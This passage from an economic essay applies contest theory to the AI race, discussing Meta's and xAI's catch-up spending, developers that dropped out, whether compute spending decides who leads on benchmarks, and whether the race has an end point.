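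| xAI's Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 6.3 | 6 |

Meta almost caught up with the leaders in 2024, then fell well behind. It spent heavily on researchers and acquisitions rather than giving up, and roughly halved the gap within a year. *The Warring States Period* attributes this to Mark Zuckerberg's view that losing the AI race would threaten the company's existence. If so, Meta resembles the players who make a last stand, and it can pay for one out of its own profits.

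SpaceX's response was more mixed. While its Grok models were uncompetitive, it rented spare computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet. Renting capacity to the leaders is a form of easing off, as the discouragement effect predicts. But it may also be a way to stay in the race, because, according to the essay, the rent should finance further training runs. By September, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's best model on the Artificial Analysis index but still five points behind Anthropic's.

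Other developers seem to have dropped out. At the end of 2023, GPT-4 was first on Epoch's index with 126. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had 118, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, both had 117. Anthropic and Google later took the lead, but the last Yi model on Epoch's list is a small one from March 2024. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, last appears in September 2023.

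Three developers were about equally far behind the leader, and the two that stayed had far richer backers than the third. This suggests that distance from the leader did not determine who would give up. However, a company with no entry may still have been training large models, since Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results.

A third possibility is that a company leaves the contest for first place but keeps selling cheaper or more specialised products. The French developer Mistral, for example, was about five points behind the leader in February 2024. It still releases models, but its Medium 3.5 was 19 points behind in April 2026, with a score that OpenAI had passed 16 months earlier. Counting only the developers that shut down would therefore miss some of the discouragement.

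### Whether spending decides each round

Spending clearly decides who can take part, but it seems to have much less influence on which participant comes first. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Both compute estimates are speculative, and training is only part of the cost of a model. If they are roughly right, this was not an all-pay auction. xAI would have had an 88% chance of winning a lottery battle and a 73% chance of winning a square-root battle, so the upset is not very surprising under either.

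OpenAI's apparent luck may have been skill, since it had been building language models for longer and may have got more out of each chip. An outsider can't tell luck from skill in a single result. The difference matters because luck averages out over many generations, while a more skilled developer would keep winning and its rivals would eventually see little point in spending.

Timing is another source of apparent luck. At the current rate of progress, a developer that releases its model a month later than planned can expect the best rival score to be about one point higher, and many leads have been smaller than that. A failed training run or a long safety test can therefore decide who leads for the next few weeks, so a lead that short is weak evidence of who is stronger.

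### Whether the race has an end

Best-of-K contests and tugs-of-war end at a defined point, and the ceilings on waste apply only to contests that have one. Nobody has defined such a point for the AI race. *The Warring States Period* describes two possible futures. If one developer's models become good enough to improve themselves rapidly, the race could end with that developer holding most of the market. If that doesn't happen within the next few years, which is the essay's base case, the lead will keep passing between developers, and they will compete on price, distribution and products built around their models.

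Späth considers AI a first-past-the-post contest for the United States and China, because the best models and the most computing power will help decide which country dominates. Other countries can get what they need from open models without reaching the frontier. He is writing about states, but companies differ in a similar way. A developer that aims for self-improving AI is in a race that could end, while one that sells models to businesses has no obvious point at which it has won.

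In the self-improvement scenario, the prize would go to whichever developer was ahead when a model crossed the threshold, however many earlier rounds that developer had lost. This resembles the incumbency contest in which only the last incumbent wins the prize, except that nobody knows which round is the last. A lead of 12 days could be worth the whole prize if it came at the right moment, and almost nothing otherwise. A developer that is behind therefore has a reason to keep spending as long as it can still hope to be first later.

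In the rotating scenario, developers are more like the incumbents who collect a payment in every period. Such a contest can go on indefinitely, and each developer leaves only when its backers stop funding it. Späth expects much to depend on whether the leading firms can prevent others from copying their models at lower cost. If they can, the gap to the open models would grow beyond half a year and each win would bring in revenue for longer. Otherwise, a developer would have to earn back the cost of each model in the few months before a free one matched it.
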